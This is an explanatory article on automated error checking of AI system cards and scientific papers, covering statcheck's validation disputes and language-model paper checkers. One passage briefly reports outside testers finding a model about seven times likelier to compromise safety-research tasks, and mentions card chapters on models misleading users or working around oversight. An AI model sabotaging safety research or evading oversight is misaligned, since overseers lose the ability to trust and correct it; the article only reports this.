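# Automated error screening of AI system cards

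## System cards and what a consistency check looks for

A system card, which some developers call a model card, is a report on what an AI model can do, how the developer tested it and what safeguards are in place. Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish these reports at or near a model's release. Outsiders rely on them heavily because the developer usually runs most of the tests itself and few other people have seen the results.

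Automated error screening uses software to read a system card and flag statements that look wrong. The most basic version is a check for internal inconsistency, which looks for two statements in the same document that cannot both be true, or a figure that does not follow from other figures in it. This check needs only the published text, not access to the model or cooperation from the developer. Whether it is worth running routinely depends on how many real errors it finds, how many false alarms it raises, and how much time people spend telling them apart.

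### From a short form to a book

*How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026), from the software-testing site Workroom Productions, suggests that system cards may go back to *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, a 2019 paper by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues. The paper proposed short documents giving a model's intended uses and its performance for different groups of people. Its two worked examples were a smiling-face detector and a toxic-comment detector.

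By 2023 documentation had widened from the model to the system around it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* also covers usage policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse. It fills the last 60 of the 100 pages of the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Much of the card is descriptive. It describes the work of more than 50 outside experts whom OpenAI engaged to probe the model, lists twelve areas of risk, and reproduces sample prompts and replies at length. It also reports occasional figures, such as the launch version scoring 19 percentage points above OpenAI's latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding "open-domain" hallucinations, which are confident false claims about the world.

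Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, 2026, ends on page 212. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, stricter for general use and looser for vetted customers. The card's chapters cover catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, harmful requests, the model's safety when acting as an agent, alignment, the model's welfare, and capabilities. The alignment chapter, which covers topics such as whether the model misleads users or works around oversight, takes 49 pages, nearly as long as the whole GPT-4 card.

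Comparing 60 pages with 212 overstates the growth a little. The two cards come from different companies, and OpenAI's is about safety and has no chapter of capability benchmarks, while Anthropic's has 40 pages of them and would still run to 172 pages without them. The growth within Anthropic's own cards is, if anything, steeper. Workroom Productions counts six pages of assessment in the card for Claude 3.5, from June 2024, and more than 200 in the one for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026. Other developers have not done the same. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the newsletter writer thezvi contrasted Anthropic's 150 pages for that model with Google's brief overview of its tests for Gemini 3 Pro, and in *GPT 5.5* he found OpenAI's card for that model stingy compared with Anthropic's. Length is therefore a strong argument for machine reading of Anthropic's cards, but a much weaker one for other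 developers' cards.

Repetition matters more than length for a consistency check. A modern card contains benchmark tables (scores on standard sets of tasks), safety test results, and conclusions about risk. The conclusions rest on results that may be a hundred pages away. Anthropic concludes, for instance, that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but that it falls short of replacing the rare experts needed to make a novel one. The same finding can appear in the executive summary, a chapter and a chart. A checker can compare these versions, any of which might contradict the others.

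A checker can also flag errors that aren't there, because two different scores for "the model" on one test may both be right. A developer saves many versions of a model during training, called checkpoints or snapshots, and may test several. Anthropic reports on final snapshots unless it specifies otherwise, but it also made a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, and it chose between Fable and Mythos depending on the test. Scores also depend on the harness, which is the software and settings used to run the model. On one part of a life-science benchmark, Anthropic's scores differ slightly from those in its earlier card for Claude Opus 5. The difference would look like a mistake if Anthropic didn't explain that it had since removed the models' access to the outside network.

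### Four kinds of fault

A system card can contradict itself, conflict with an outside source, omit something it should include, or make a false statement that is consistent with the rest of the card. A reader who has only the card can confirm only the self-contradictions.

Some inconsistencies are trivial. In the overview of the GPT-4 card, OpenAI places the observed safety challenges in Section 1, but the chapter of that name is Section 2, presumably because someone forgot to count the introduction. Others are harder to judge. In its executive summary, Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as having "more permissive safeguards" than Fable 5.1 in biology and cybersecurity. Ten pages later, explaining which configuration it tested, it writes that Mythos 5.1 "has no safeguards". Taken literally, the two descriptions contradict each other. The later one may be shorthand for the absence of Fable's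 extra blocks, but readers of a safety report shouldn't have to guess. A checker that flagged the pair would be useful even if Anthropic changed only the wording.

A checker that reads only the system card can't detect a conflict with an outside source. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 opens with a list of corrections, one of which concerns a promise the company made in its card for Opus 4.5. The Opus 4.6 card had restated the promise as applying to "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5, but the original wording was "all future frontier models", which is narrower.

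Identifying an omission requires a standard for what a card should contain, and that standard also comes from outside the card. The *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, criticizes Anthropic for no longer disclosing certain details about contamination, meaning test material that ended up in the training data. The reviewers could see the gap because they had four earlier Anthropic cards to compare. Some omissions are visible in the card itself. For example, thezvi objects to passages in both Google's and Anthropic's cards where the developer mentions a test, claims to have learned from it and withholds the result. This is annoying, but it is a contradiction only if the developer promised to give the result in a later section and that section does not include it.

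Emphasis does not fit neatly into these categories. Simula also reports that outside testers found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety-research tasks, and that Anthropic printed this finding beneath a reassuring headline. A consistency check would pass both if the headline were vague enough not to contradict the finding.

The most serious limit of a consistency check is that it cannot catch a false statement that agrees with the rest of the card. In the original card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic wrote that it had trained the model only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles, but it had trained on a reshuffled mixture of the public training and test sets. Anthropic corrected the claim in the changelog of its *System Card* (2025) and added that all the scores it reported came from a separate, semi-private set on which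 it had not trained. The original claim was specific and plausible, and checking it required knowing what went into the training. Outsiders cannot rely on repeating the tests either. Simula found that several of the strongest results in the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card depend on internal testing frameworks, large computing budgets or configurations that the public cannot obtain.

Whether a consistency check can catch an error can depend on how often the developer repeated it. Anthropic's corrections to the Opus 4.6 card include changing a score on MMMU-Pro, a test of reasoning about images and text, from 70.7% to 70.6%. Software could have caught this error before publication if another table in the card already had 70.6%, but if every mention had 70.7%, only someone with the test results could have. The same applies to a correction in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, which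 changed "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget" (tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). The changelog entries give the old and new wording but not how anyone noticed the errors. They do show that developers publish cards with such errors and will fix them.

### A mismatch in a published preprint

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from June, contains a clearer example of a contradiction. It presents a tool that gathers published AI test results into a common record and marks what is missing. In version 2, the abstract lists 10 stakeholder interviews and 101,843 results, while the introduction lists 12 stakeholders and 101,955 results. The numbers of models (5,816) and benchmarks (635) are the same in both places.

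The collection grows, and an appendix dates the larger figure to June 4, 2026, so the smaller one may be an earlier count that the authors forgot to update. But the abstract gives no date for the smaller figure, and the numbers of models and benchmarks are the same for both. A reader therefore has two totals for what looks like one collection, with no explanation for the difference of 112 results.

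The interview counts also conflict, but confirming this takes more care. "10 interviews" and "interviews with 12 stakeholders" would be compatible if two of the interviews had two guests each, a possibility that a checker would miss if it flagged the pair immediately. The appendices rule out this explanation. In one appendix, the authors write that they conducted 12 interviews, then at the end that they conducted ten. Their table of participants has twelve rows. Another appendix has "ten practitioners" and describes the interviews as ongoing.

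Reuel and colleagues also label their interviewees inconsistently. The main text cites technical interviewees T6 and T7, but the T labels in the participant table stop at T5. The table lists two people with technical roles as P6 and P7, although P is the label for policy. These are probably T6 and T7 with the wrong letter.

So at least one of the interview counts is wrong, or needs an explanation that the paper doesn't give. The twelve rows suggest that ten is the outdated number, and "ongoing" hints at how it became outdated, but this is a guess. The text alone doesn't show which figure is right or why they differ, so someone would have to ask the authors. The mismatch doesn't discredit the paper's findings on how AI developers report their tests, which don't depend on whether ten or twelve people gave interviews. A flag from a checker is likewise a reason to ask a question, and the answer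 may turn out to be a typing error.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Any checker will miss some mistakes and flag some correct statements. This applies both to fixed-rule programs such as statcheck, which recomputes published statistics by formula, and to large language models instructed to look for errors. Four numbers describe how well a checker performs. As an invented example, suppose a card contains 1,000 checkable statements, 20 of them are wrong, and the checker raises 50 flags.

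| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong statements | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Correct statements | 35 | 945 | 980 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of checkable statements that are wrong (20 of 1,000, or 2%). Recall is the share of wrong statements that the checker flags (15 of 20, or 75%). Precision is the share of flagged statements that are wrong (15 of 50, or 30%). The false-alarm rate is the share of correct statements that the checker flags (35 of 980, or about 3.6%).

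The last two numbers describe the same 35 mistakes and leave very different impressions. A checker that wrongly flags fewer than 4% of correct statements sounds excellent. The person who has to work through its output finds that 70% of the flags are worthless. Both descriptions are accurate, and the gap between them comes from the base rate, since correct statements outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1. Writing *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false-alarm rate,

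precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

When the same checker screens a more carefully written document, in which only 0.5% of the statements are wrong, its precision drops from 30% to just under 10%. Precision measured on one kind of document therefore applies to another only if their base rates of error are similar.

All four numbers also depend on human decisions. Someone has to decide whether to count each sentence, each number, or each pair of numbers that ought to agree as one statement. Counting pairs makes the pool of correct items far larger and the false-alarm rate correspondingly smaller, even though the checker hasn't changed. Precision depends on what the judge counts as an error, such as whether the pair of remarks about Mythos 5.1's safeguards qualifies, so a strict judge and a lenient one would calculate different precision for the same list of flags. Recall is hard to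 measure because it requires the total number of errors in a document, which nobody knows for a real one. Researchers therefore plant errors and count how many the checker finds.

The term "false-positive rate" also has two meanings. Some papers use it for the share of flags that are false, which is one minus precision and comes to 70% in the table. Others use it for the share of correct statements that a checker flags, which is 3.6%. Developers use the term loosely too. In the executive summary of the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic refers to its safety classifiers' "false positive rate" and explains that a false positive is a use the classifier should not have blocked, but does not specify whether the rate is a share of all blocked uses or of all harmless ones. A reader has to check the denominator of each rate before comparing two of them.

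## Fixed-rule screening of published statistics with statcheck

The best-studied fixed-rule checker is probably statcheck, which checks one type of result in psychology papers. Sacha Epskamp and Michèle Nuijten wrote it as a free package for R, a programming language for statistics. In *The Integrity of Psychological Research*, an interview published by the Association for Psychological Science, Nuijten traces the idea to researchers who had gone through over a thousand results by hand. The work was slow and error-prone, so she and a friend decided to automate it. Researchers have since run statcheck on hundreds of thousands of results, compared it with human checkers, and argued in detail about how often it is wrong.

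### From a sentence to a verdict

The program checks p-values. Suppose a psychologist gives a memory test to two groups of 15 people, and the group that drank coffee scores higher. The difference may be due to chance. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if coffee had no effect. By convention, psychologists call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below .05.

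A paper might report the result as *t*(28) = 2.20, *p* = .04. The 2.20 is the test statistic, which in this case is the difference between the two averages divided by a measure of how much that difference varies by chance. The 28 is the degrees of freedom, which for two groups is the number of people minus two. These two numbers determine the third:

*p* = 2 × P(*T* ≥ |*t*|),

where *T* follows a bell-shaped curve, the t-distribution, whose exact shape depends on the degrees of freedom. The factor of 2 makes the test two-sided, meaning that it counts a difference in either direction. For *t*(28) = 2.20, the formula gives .036. Other common tests use other curves, but they too have a formula that leads from the reported statistic to the p-value.

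Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, describe the algorithm in four steps:

1. statcheck converts the article from PDF or HTML to plain text. HTML usually converts well, but some publishers' PDFs contain small images in place of signs such as "<" and "=", and these disappear.
2. It searches the text for results in the exact format that the American Psychological Association (APA) prescribes, which is the letter for the test, the degrees of freedom in brackets, the test statistic, and then the p-value.
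3. It recomputes the p-value from the test statistic and the degrees of freedom, treating the test as two-sided.
4. It compares the reported p-value with the recomputed one. If they disagree by more than rounding allows, it labels the result inconsistent. If the disagreement also moves the result across the .05 line, it labels the result grossly inconsistent.

In the coffee example, *p* = .04 is consistent, because .036 rounds to .04. If the paper reported *p* = .03, statcheck would label it inconsistent. The error may come from truncating .036 instead of rounding it, and the result would still be significant. If the paper reported *p* = .06, statcheck would label it grossly inconsistent, because the reported *p*-value is non-significant but the recomputed one is significant.

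The test statistic is also rounded, and statcheck allows for this. A reported 2.20 could be anything from 2.195 to 2.205, a range too narrow to change these verdicts. Rounding does matter for *t*(28) = 2.0, *p* < .05, an example from Nuijten and colleagues. A *t* of exactly 2.0 gives *p* = .055, which contradicts the reported *p* < .05. But the 2.0 could have been rounded from 2.05, which gives *p* = .0498, so statcheck accepts the result.

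One-sided tests are harder for statcheck to check. A researcher who predicted that coffee would help may count only differences in that direction, which halves the p-value to .018. To avoid flagging such cases, statcheck can search the article for "one-tailed", "one-sided" or "directional". If one of these words appears and the result would be correct as a one-sided test, the program passes it. The word can be anywhere in the article, so it may refer to a different test. The program can also flag a correct one-sided result. *What statcheck Can and Cannot Do*, the package's manual, describes a researcher who predicted a negative effect and found a positive one. The correct p-value is then one minus half the two-sided value, which statcheck doesn't recognize.

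A flag does not identify whether the test statistic, the degrees of freedom or the p-value is wrong. If a typist changes *F*(2, 56) = 12.03 to 1.203 but leaves the correct *p* < .001 alone, statcheck reports a gross inconsistency. The program also doesn't check how the paper describes the result. According to the manual, it passes "a significant difference, *t*(99) = 1.95, *p* = .05" because the true value of .054 rounds to .05, although a human reader would object that .054 isn't significant.

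### What the 2015 census found

Nuijten and colleagues ran statcheck on 30,717 articles that eight psychology journals published between 1985 and 2013. They used only HTML versions, to avoid the problems with PDFs. The program extracted 258,105 p-values from 16,695 of the articles.

| | Articles with readable results | p-values |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent | 49.6% had at least one | 9.7% |
| Grossly inconsistent | 12.9% had at least one | 1.4% |

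The other 14,022 articles, or 45.6%, yielded no readable results. Some contained no significance tests, while others reported them in tables or in a different format, and the program can't distinguish between these cases. statcheck found results in 85.1% of articles in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* but in only 24.1% of the psychology articles from the publisher PLOS. Half of the articles with readable results had at least one flag, which is 27% of all articles in the sample, so "half of psychology papers contain an error" misquotes the finding.

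In the table, the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* had the highest share of articles with an inconsistency, 57.6%, but one of the lowest shares of inconsistent p-values per article, 9.0%. Its articles contain more p-values, so each has more chances to include an inconsistent one. For the same reason, a 200-page report could contain inconsistencies even if its authors were unusually careful.

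Most of the inconsistencies were harmless slips, such as .37 for .38. The gross ones were more worrying because they tended to favor the authors. Among p-values reported as significant, 1.56% were grossly inconsistent, against 0.97% of those reported as non-significant. Nuijten and colleagues couldn't determine why. Authors may round down on purpose, or they may check welcome results less carefully than unwelcome ones. Or authors may err equally in both directions, and journals may prefer to publish the papers with significant results.

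All these figures count statcheck's flags, not errors a person had confirmed. Their value as evidence about psychology depends on how often the flags are right.

### The developers' validation

Measuring this requires a set of results that have already been checked. Jelte Wicherts, a co-author of the census, and two colleagues produced one in 2011 by checking 49 psychology articles by hand. In the 2015 paper, Nuijten and colleagues ran statcheck on the same articles. It extracted 67.5% of the 1,148 results that the coders had recorded. Most of the results it missed were in tables or had an extra number, such as an effect size, between the test statistic and the p-value. statcheck flagged 7.2% of the results it extracted as inconsistent, while the coders had flagged 4.3% of all the results they recorded.

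The developers' best-known figure, an overall accuracy of 96.2% to 99.9%, comes from a follow-up, *The validity of the tool “statcheck” in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (2017). They dropped one article that its journal had retracted for misconduct, leaving 48 articles with 1,120 results, and compared the program's classifications with the coders' one by one. A newer version of statcheck extracted 685 of the results, or 61.2%. Accuracy is the share of those 685 that it classified correctly, so the other 435 are excluded. The statcheck website limits the claim to "extracted results". Nuijten (2018), in *statcheck a spellchecker for statistics*, gives the same range and adds that the program detects about 60% of reported statistics.

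When errors are rare, a program can score high accuracy without finding any of them. *Using AI-Powered Data Extraction to Improve Reproducibility in Scientific Literature* (Pleunes, 2025), a bachelor's thesis from Leiden University, reproduces the counts behind statcheck's accuracy percentages. By the coders' definition, 34 of the 685 extracted results were inconsistent. With its default settings, statcheck flagged all 34, along with 26 correct results, for an accuracy of 96.2%. A program that never flagged anything would have been right about the 651 correct results and scored 95.0%. The 99.9% accuracy is for detecting gross inconsistencies with the search for one-sided tests switched on. Only 8 of the 685 results were grossly inconsistent, so a program that flagged nothing would have scored 98.8%.

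The headline figure obscures both statcheck's strength and its weakness. Statcheck found every inconsistency in the results it extracted, while a program that flags nothing would have found none. But with these settings, only 34 of its 60 flags (57%) were correct.

### Schmidt's objection

Thomas Schmidt, an experimental psychologist, examined statcheck's errors after it flagged two of his papers in a mass online posting of its reports. His main complaint in *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (2016) is that statcheck can't handle corrected p-values.

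Some researchers correct p-values because they ran many tests, and twenty tests at the .05 level can be expected to produce one significant result by chance. The Bonferroni correction, a common remedy, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. Other researchers correct for data that don't meet a test's assumptions. When a study measures the same people several times, the ordinary F test can give p-values that are too small. The Greenhouse–Geisser and Huynh–Feldt corrections fix this by multiplying the degrees of freedom by a number between zero and one, which raises the p-value and leaves F unchanged. The corrected degrees of freedom are awkward fractions, so according to Schmidt, researchers usually print the original ones next to the corrected p-value and mention the correction in the text.

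Statcheck checks only whether the test statistic, degrees of freedom and *p*-value match, so it can report an error when a paper gives a corrected *p*-value with uncorrected degrees of freedom. One of Schmidt's results was *F*(3, 21) = 3.37, *p* = .053. Statcheck computed *p* = .038 from the uncorrected degrees of freedom and reported an error that might change the significance of the result. Schmidt is more concerned about papers that omit a necessary correction, because their numbers match and statcheck passes them.

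In the first of Schmidt's papers, statcheck extracted 86 of 98 tests and raised 18 flags. Schmidt counts 4 of these as real mistakes and 14 as false alarms. In the second paper, it extracted 51 of 82 tests and raised 17 flags, which he counts as 1 real mistake and 16 false alarms. By his count, 5 of the 35 flags across both papers (14%) were correct.

One of the 14 false alarms may be a real error. It concerns a chi-square statistic of 0.13 with one degree of freedom and *p* = .929, which statcheck recomputed as .718. Schmidt ridicules the recalculation, but .718 is the right value for those numbers. Unless statcheck extracted them incorrectly, his paper contains another mistake, though it would hardly change his overall result.

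Two papers by an author who routinely uses the Huynh–Feldt correction are not a representative sample of psychology. The developers had argued in 2015 that corrections were too rare to matter, because only 0.3% of their articles contained the word "Bonferroni" and 0.03% contained "Huynh-Feldt". Schmidt searched about 800 papers on his own computer and found "Bonferroni" in 7.6%. He also pointed out that two of the 49 hand-checked articles used Huynh–Feldt corrections. If the true rate were 0.03%, the chance of finding two or more among 49 articles would be about one in 10,000.

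### The replies, and what corrections explain

Nuijten answered Schmidt's first email by apologizing for the false alarms and confirming that statcheck could not handle corrected p-values. The developers were firmer in a public reply, Retraction Watch's *Statcheck response* (2016), where they pointed to their comparison with manual checks and maintained that they had clearly noted the program's shortcomings in their publications. The 2015 paper does warn plainly that statcheck will mark some correct p-values as errors.

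In their 2017 follow-up, the developers conceded that corrections were more common than they had first estimated, but denied that this explained the high error rates. They examined articles that used one of five corrections, and Pleunes reproduces their figures. Of the 798 inconsistencies in these articles, 97 (12.2%) were associated with a correction. The share was a third for Greenhouse–Geisser and zero for two of the other corrections. Without those 97, statcheck would still have flagged 12.5% of the results in these articles, a higher share than in the census.

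Schmidt also cites evidence that supports the developers. The psychologist Daniël Lakens reanalyzed the census data and found that in about a third of the inconsistencies, the reported p-value was higher than the recomputed one. The corrections Schmidt describes raise p-values, so they can explain at most that third. The developers were therefore right about the census, but Schmidt was also right about individual papers, because a problem that hardly affects an average over 250,000 results can still seriously distort the report an author receives.

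Nuijten and Polanin (2020), in *statcheck*, go further and advise authors to avoid the mismatch. Authors who adjust for violated assumptions should report the fully corrected result, including the degrees of freedom. Those who run several tests should divide the .05 threshold by the number of tests and leave the p-values unadjusted. Readers could then recompute every result from the page. This is good advice, but it reclassifies Schmidt's results as badly reported instead of wrongly flagged.

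### Why the two sides' figures differ

In a postscript of November 2017, Schmidt recalculated statcheck's performance from the developers' own data. By his count, it made 29 correct flags and 19 false ones, missed an estimated 27 inconsistencies and left 435 results unread. On these figures, 60.4% of its flags were right and it caught 52% of the errors. The developers had reported that it caught between 85.3% and 100% of them.

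Both sides' arithmetic is correct. Schmidt's count of 27 missed errors combines 5 among the results that statcheck extracted with an estimated 22 or so among the 435 it didn't extract. The estimate assumes that both groups had the same error rate, about 5%. This seems reasonable, since Nuijten and colleagues had themselves concluded that results in APA format are no more or less error-prone than others.

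The other disagreement is about what counts as an error. The developers also reported their results under a stricter definition, which treats 18 more of the extracted results as inconsistent. Seven of these have *p* = .000, which is impossible because a p-value can't be exactly zero. The other 11 have a Huynh–Feldt correction next to uncorrected degrees of freedom. The table applies both definitions to the counts that Pleunes reproduces, with the search for one-sided tests off and on. The last column adds the errors that the unread results would contain if they had the same error rate as the rest.

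| Definition of an error | One-sided search | Correct flags | False flags | Precision | Recall, extracted results | Recall, all results (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coders' | Off | 34 | 26 | 57% | 100% | 61% |
| Coders' | On | 29 | 19 | 60% | 85% | 52% |
| Stricter | Off | 52 | 8 | 87% | 100% | 61% |
| Stricter | On | 47 | 1 | 98% | 90% | 55% |

Schmidt's figures are in the second row. The stricter definition raises precision from 60% to 98% for the same program, articles and 48 flags. It barely changes recall, which depends mostly on whether the unread results are counted. Switching on the one-sided search removes seven false flags but causes the program to miss five real errors.

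A flagged result may therefore have an innocent explanation somewhere in the text. A paper with no flags may still contain these errors, because statcheck misses about 40 to 50% of them.

The choice of definition also affects the census, which ran with the one-sided search on. In the validation, statcheck raised 48 flags with that setting, while the coders' definition gives 34 errors. If the same ratio held in the census, the share of inconsistent p-values would be about 7% instead of 9.7%, and 7% is still high for peer-reviewed results. This is a rough estimate from 48 articles, and the coders recorded only results that authors reported as significant.

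### Böschen's test strings

Ingmar Böschen, a psychologist at the University of Hamburg, argues that statcheck's design is flawed. For *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker* (2024), he wrote 187 short strings of text with made-up results and ran statcheck on them.

Ten of the strings were standard results, and statcheck handled them correctly. Another 52 had a single letter in place of the test's name, as in "A(12)=.3, p<.05", with one string for each capital and lowercase letter. statcheck extracted 46 of these. It treated three correctly but mistook the other 43 for chi-square tests and recomputed their p-values accordingly. Böschen suspects that the cause is the Greek letter in χ², which often gets lost when software converts a PDF to text, so the program has to accept almost anything in its place. The manual describes what may be the same problem. The program sometimes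 mistook Z tests for chi-square tests, so the manual tells users to type a space before a Z test, a fix it calls "an ugly hack".

Psychologists don't report a test called A, but statcheck made the same mistake with R², which authors do report with a p-value. R² is a common measure of how well a statistical model fits the data. The developers' validation could not have revealed this problem, because the hand-coded set contained only t, F and chi-square tests, and the comparison covered only results that both the coders and statcheck had found. The comparison would therefore have excluded any R² that statcheck extracted and misread.

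Böschen's last 21 strings illustrate common ways of writing a result that statcheck doesn't extract. They include a semicolon instead of a comma, square brackets instead of round ones, an effect size before the p-value, a comma in a number above a thousand, and a typing error in the p-value. He considers this the worst flaw because statcheck is supposed to work like a spellchecker, and it can't flag errors in results it doesn't extract. He adds that results may pass the check at journals that use statcheck only because the program didn't recognize them.

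Böschen's data show what statcheck does with a given string but not how often such strings occur, so they can't support an error rate. He also ran his own competing extraction tool on the same 187 strings with near-perfect results, although he chose the strings himself. He tested version 1.4.0 of statcheck, and the package description *Extract Statistics from Articles and Recompute P-Values* (2024) is for version 1.5.0, so some of the faults may have been fixed. The developers had acknowledged from the start that statcheck depends on APA format. In 2015, Nuijten and colleagues listed effect sizes and tables among the things it can't read, and they concluded that it was suitable for screening large numbers of papers as long as people interpreted the results with care. Böschen concludes that nobody should use it. That goes too far for researchers who write in APA format, since a free program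 that finds over half of their errors in seconds is worth running.

### A format and a formula

statcheck works as well as it does because psychologists agreed on a format long before anyone thought of checking it by machine. The APA format puts the three numbers next to each other and labels them, so a simple text search can find them. The formula then gives the correct p-value without any knowledge of the study. When Nuijten and colleagues compared the p-values from R with those from Excel, they agreed to the tenth decimal place. People can argue about what a mismatch means, but not about whether it exists.

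The format is the easier of the two to do without. Pleunes had a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, find results in any format, then used ordinary code to recalculate them. On 40 of the hand-checked articles, this combination found 805 of 869 results, or 93%, and classified 97% to 99% of them correctly. The comparison with statcheck's 61% is a little unfair, because he left out eight articles whose HTML versions were missing tables that contained results.

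He had much less success with the GRIM test, which checks whether a reported average is possible. If 20 people answer a question with whole numbers, the average must be a multiple of 0.05, so 3.47 can't be right. The formula is even simpler, but papers often give the average in one place and the number of people in another, and they may never mention that the answers were whole numbers. The model often failed to connect these details or to determine whether the test applied.

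The papers in this dispute contain similar scattered arithmetic errors. Nuijten and colleagues say they downloaded articles from "six flagship psychology journals" but list five. Böschen writes that statcheck detected 43 of the 52 strings in one of his sets and names the eight it missed, which makes 51. In the 2017 validation, the developers listed five false positives in one cell of their results table when the correct number was one. Pleunes noticed because the table's percentages didn't follow from the counts, and the developers corrected the error after he contacted them. All of these errors can be found with simple arithmetic, but statcheck would have missed them because none involves a p-value in APA format.

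## Language models run on published papers

A large language model doesn't need results in a fixed format, so it can look for the scattered arithmetic errors that statcheck misses. Starting around the end of 2024, several groups ran these models on published papers without knowing beforehand which contained mistakes. One checker flagged 3% of its papers, while others flagged nearly all of theirs. People have confirmed or rejected only a tiny fraction of the flags.

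### A missing zero

A paper about black plastic prompted much of this work. In 2024, Megan Liu and two colleagues reported finding flame retardants in black plastic household items. They estimated that someone using contaminated kitchen utensils would take in 34,700 nanograms a day of the retardant BDE-209. They compared this with the US reference dose, a benchmark for judging possible health effects, which is 7,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight per day. For a 60-kilogram adult, that comes to 420,000 nanograms a day, but the paper gave 42,000, an error that Liu, Brandsma and Schreder (2024) acknowledged in *Corrigendum to ‘From e-waste to living space’*.

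The authors had calculated 7,000 × 60 as 42,000 instead of 420,000. With the correct product, the estimated intake was about 8% of the reference dose, not 83%, and they changed their statement that it "would approach" the dose to "an order of magnitude lower". Spotting this error requires no knowledge of chemistry, yet it remained in the published paper.

The same estimate contained a second error, which was found later. The authors had misread the exposure formula, which they took from a 2018 study. A second *Corrigendum to ‘From e-waste to living space’* (Liu, Brandsma and Schreder, 2025) reduced the estimate from 34,700 nanograms to 7,900, or about 2% of the reference dose. A checker could have found the missing zero with the paper alone, but it would also have needed the 2018 study to find the misread formula. The authors maintain that neither error affects their main finding that the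 products contain flame retardants.

### Volunteers and a token

The missing zero inspired Steve Newman to start the Black Spatula Project, an open initiative to test how many errors language models can detect in scientific papers and which models and prompts work best. He is mainly interested in honest mistakes, and FQxI's *The AI Paper Proofers* reports that he also hopes to learn which kinds are most common in each field.

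The Black Spatula Project depends on volunteers. On its home page, it asks them to run papers through any model they have access to and save the prompts and results in shared spreadsheets. Experts can sign up to verify the results. The project's list of possible errors includes miscalculations, unsuitable methods, mismatches between tables and text, invalid citations and typos. Volunteers also warn one another that converting PDFs to text can garble formulas, which is also a problem for statcheck.

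By March 2025, the project had analyzed about 500 papers for 15 cents to several dollars each. These figures come from heise online's *No more calculation errors?*, which summarizes a report in *Nature* and also gives a false-alarm rate of around 10%. It doesn't specify whether this is a share of the flags, which would make the checker very good, or of the correct papers. In the second case, if 25 of the 500 papers had a serious error and the checker found all of them, it would also flag about 48 of the other 475. Only about a third of the flagged papers would then have a serious error.

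YesNoError, the other early project, was much faster. heise online reports that it analyzed more than 37,000 papers in the two months after its launch. It uses several agents (models set up to carry out a task on their own) based on OpenAI's o1. Each looks for a particular type of error, and a language model combines their findings. The project's cryptocurrency token lets users request priority reviews of papers, according to CoinDesk. Olatunji reported in *yesnoerror’s YNE Token Surges Over 80% Following Reid Hoffman’s Endorsement* that the token's price jumped after Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder, praised the project, but that jump isn't evidence that the checker's flags are correct.

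The project's dashboard, yesnoerror's *Eliminate errors in scientific papers*, counted 40,318 papers in December 2025, only about 3,000 more than the *Nature* report gave nine months earlier. It had flagged 1,333 papers (3.3%) for a total of 3,544 issues. Of the flagged papers, 1,256 had an issue with the writing, 180 with the math and 17 with a figure. The examples on the first page of results are mostly trivial, such as "Exendien-4" for "Exendin-4". One flag concerns leftover formatting code in a paper on diet soda, but the code may well come from YesNoError's own conversion of the PDF rather than from the paper.

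The dashboard's counts by source add up to 43,692 papers, which is 3,374 more than the total. Some papers may come from two sources, or the project may have collected papers that it never processed.

No independent count of correct flags seems to exist for either project. According to heise online, people still had to check most of YesNoError's flags, and Newman told *Nature* that finding experts to do this was his project's biggest bottleneck. YesNoError planned to pay reviewers in cryptocurrency through ResearchHub, an online platform for researchers, but its dashboard doesn't show how many issues anyone has confirmed. The Black Spatula Project appears to be inactive. In May 2026, its home page still recommended models from around the end of 2024 and showed no results.

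### Two passes with GPT-5

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-5 to look for errors in 2,500 machine-learning papers, then checked a sample of the possible errors it flagged. They drew the papers, which date from 2018 to 2025, at random from two conferences, ICLR (1,600 papers) and NeurIPS (500), and a journal, TMLR (400).

GPT-5 checks each paper twice. On the first pass, it lists objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and contradictions. On the second, it rechecks each item and removes likely false alarms. It also marks an item as "substantive" if the mistake could change some of the paper's results, alter how readers interpret them, or seriously confuse a typical reader. The instructions for both passes exclude matters of judgment, such as novelty and writing quality. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, then sorts the items into four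 categories, and another GPT-5 step suggests corrections. The whole process costs less than 50 cents per paper.

The checker raised an average of 4.66 flags per paper and flagged 2,481 of the 2,500 papers, or 99.2%. The second figure adds almost no information to the first, because about 99% of papers would get at least one flag if the same number of flags were spread randomly across the papers.

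Some of the confirmed errors are the kind that a consistency check of a system card should find. One robotics paper gave the number of steps in an optimization procedure as 500 on page 5 and 1,000 in a table on page 10. Other errors took expertise to confirm. One paper claimed to prove that a certain method of summarizing networks never gives two different networks the same summary. The checker flagged a gap in the proof, and the human reviewer then showed that the theorem was false by constructing two tiny networks, one with the values 0 and 2 and the other with 1 and 3. The method adds a transformed copy of each value, and a permitted transformation swaps 0 with 1 and 2 with 3, so both networks have the summary {0, 1, 2, 3}.

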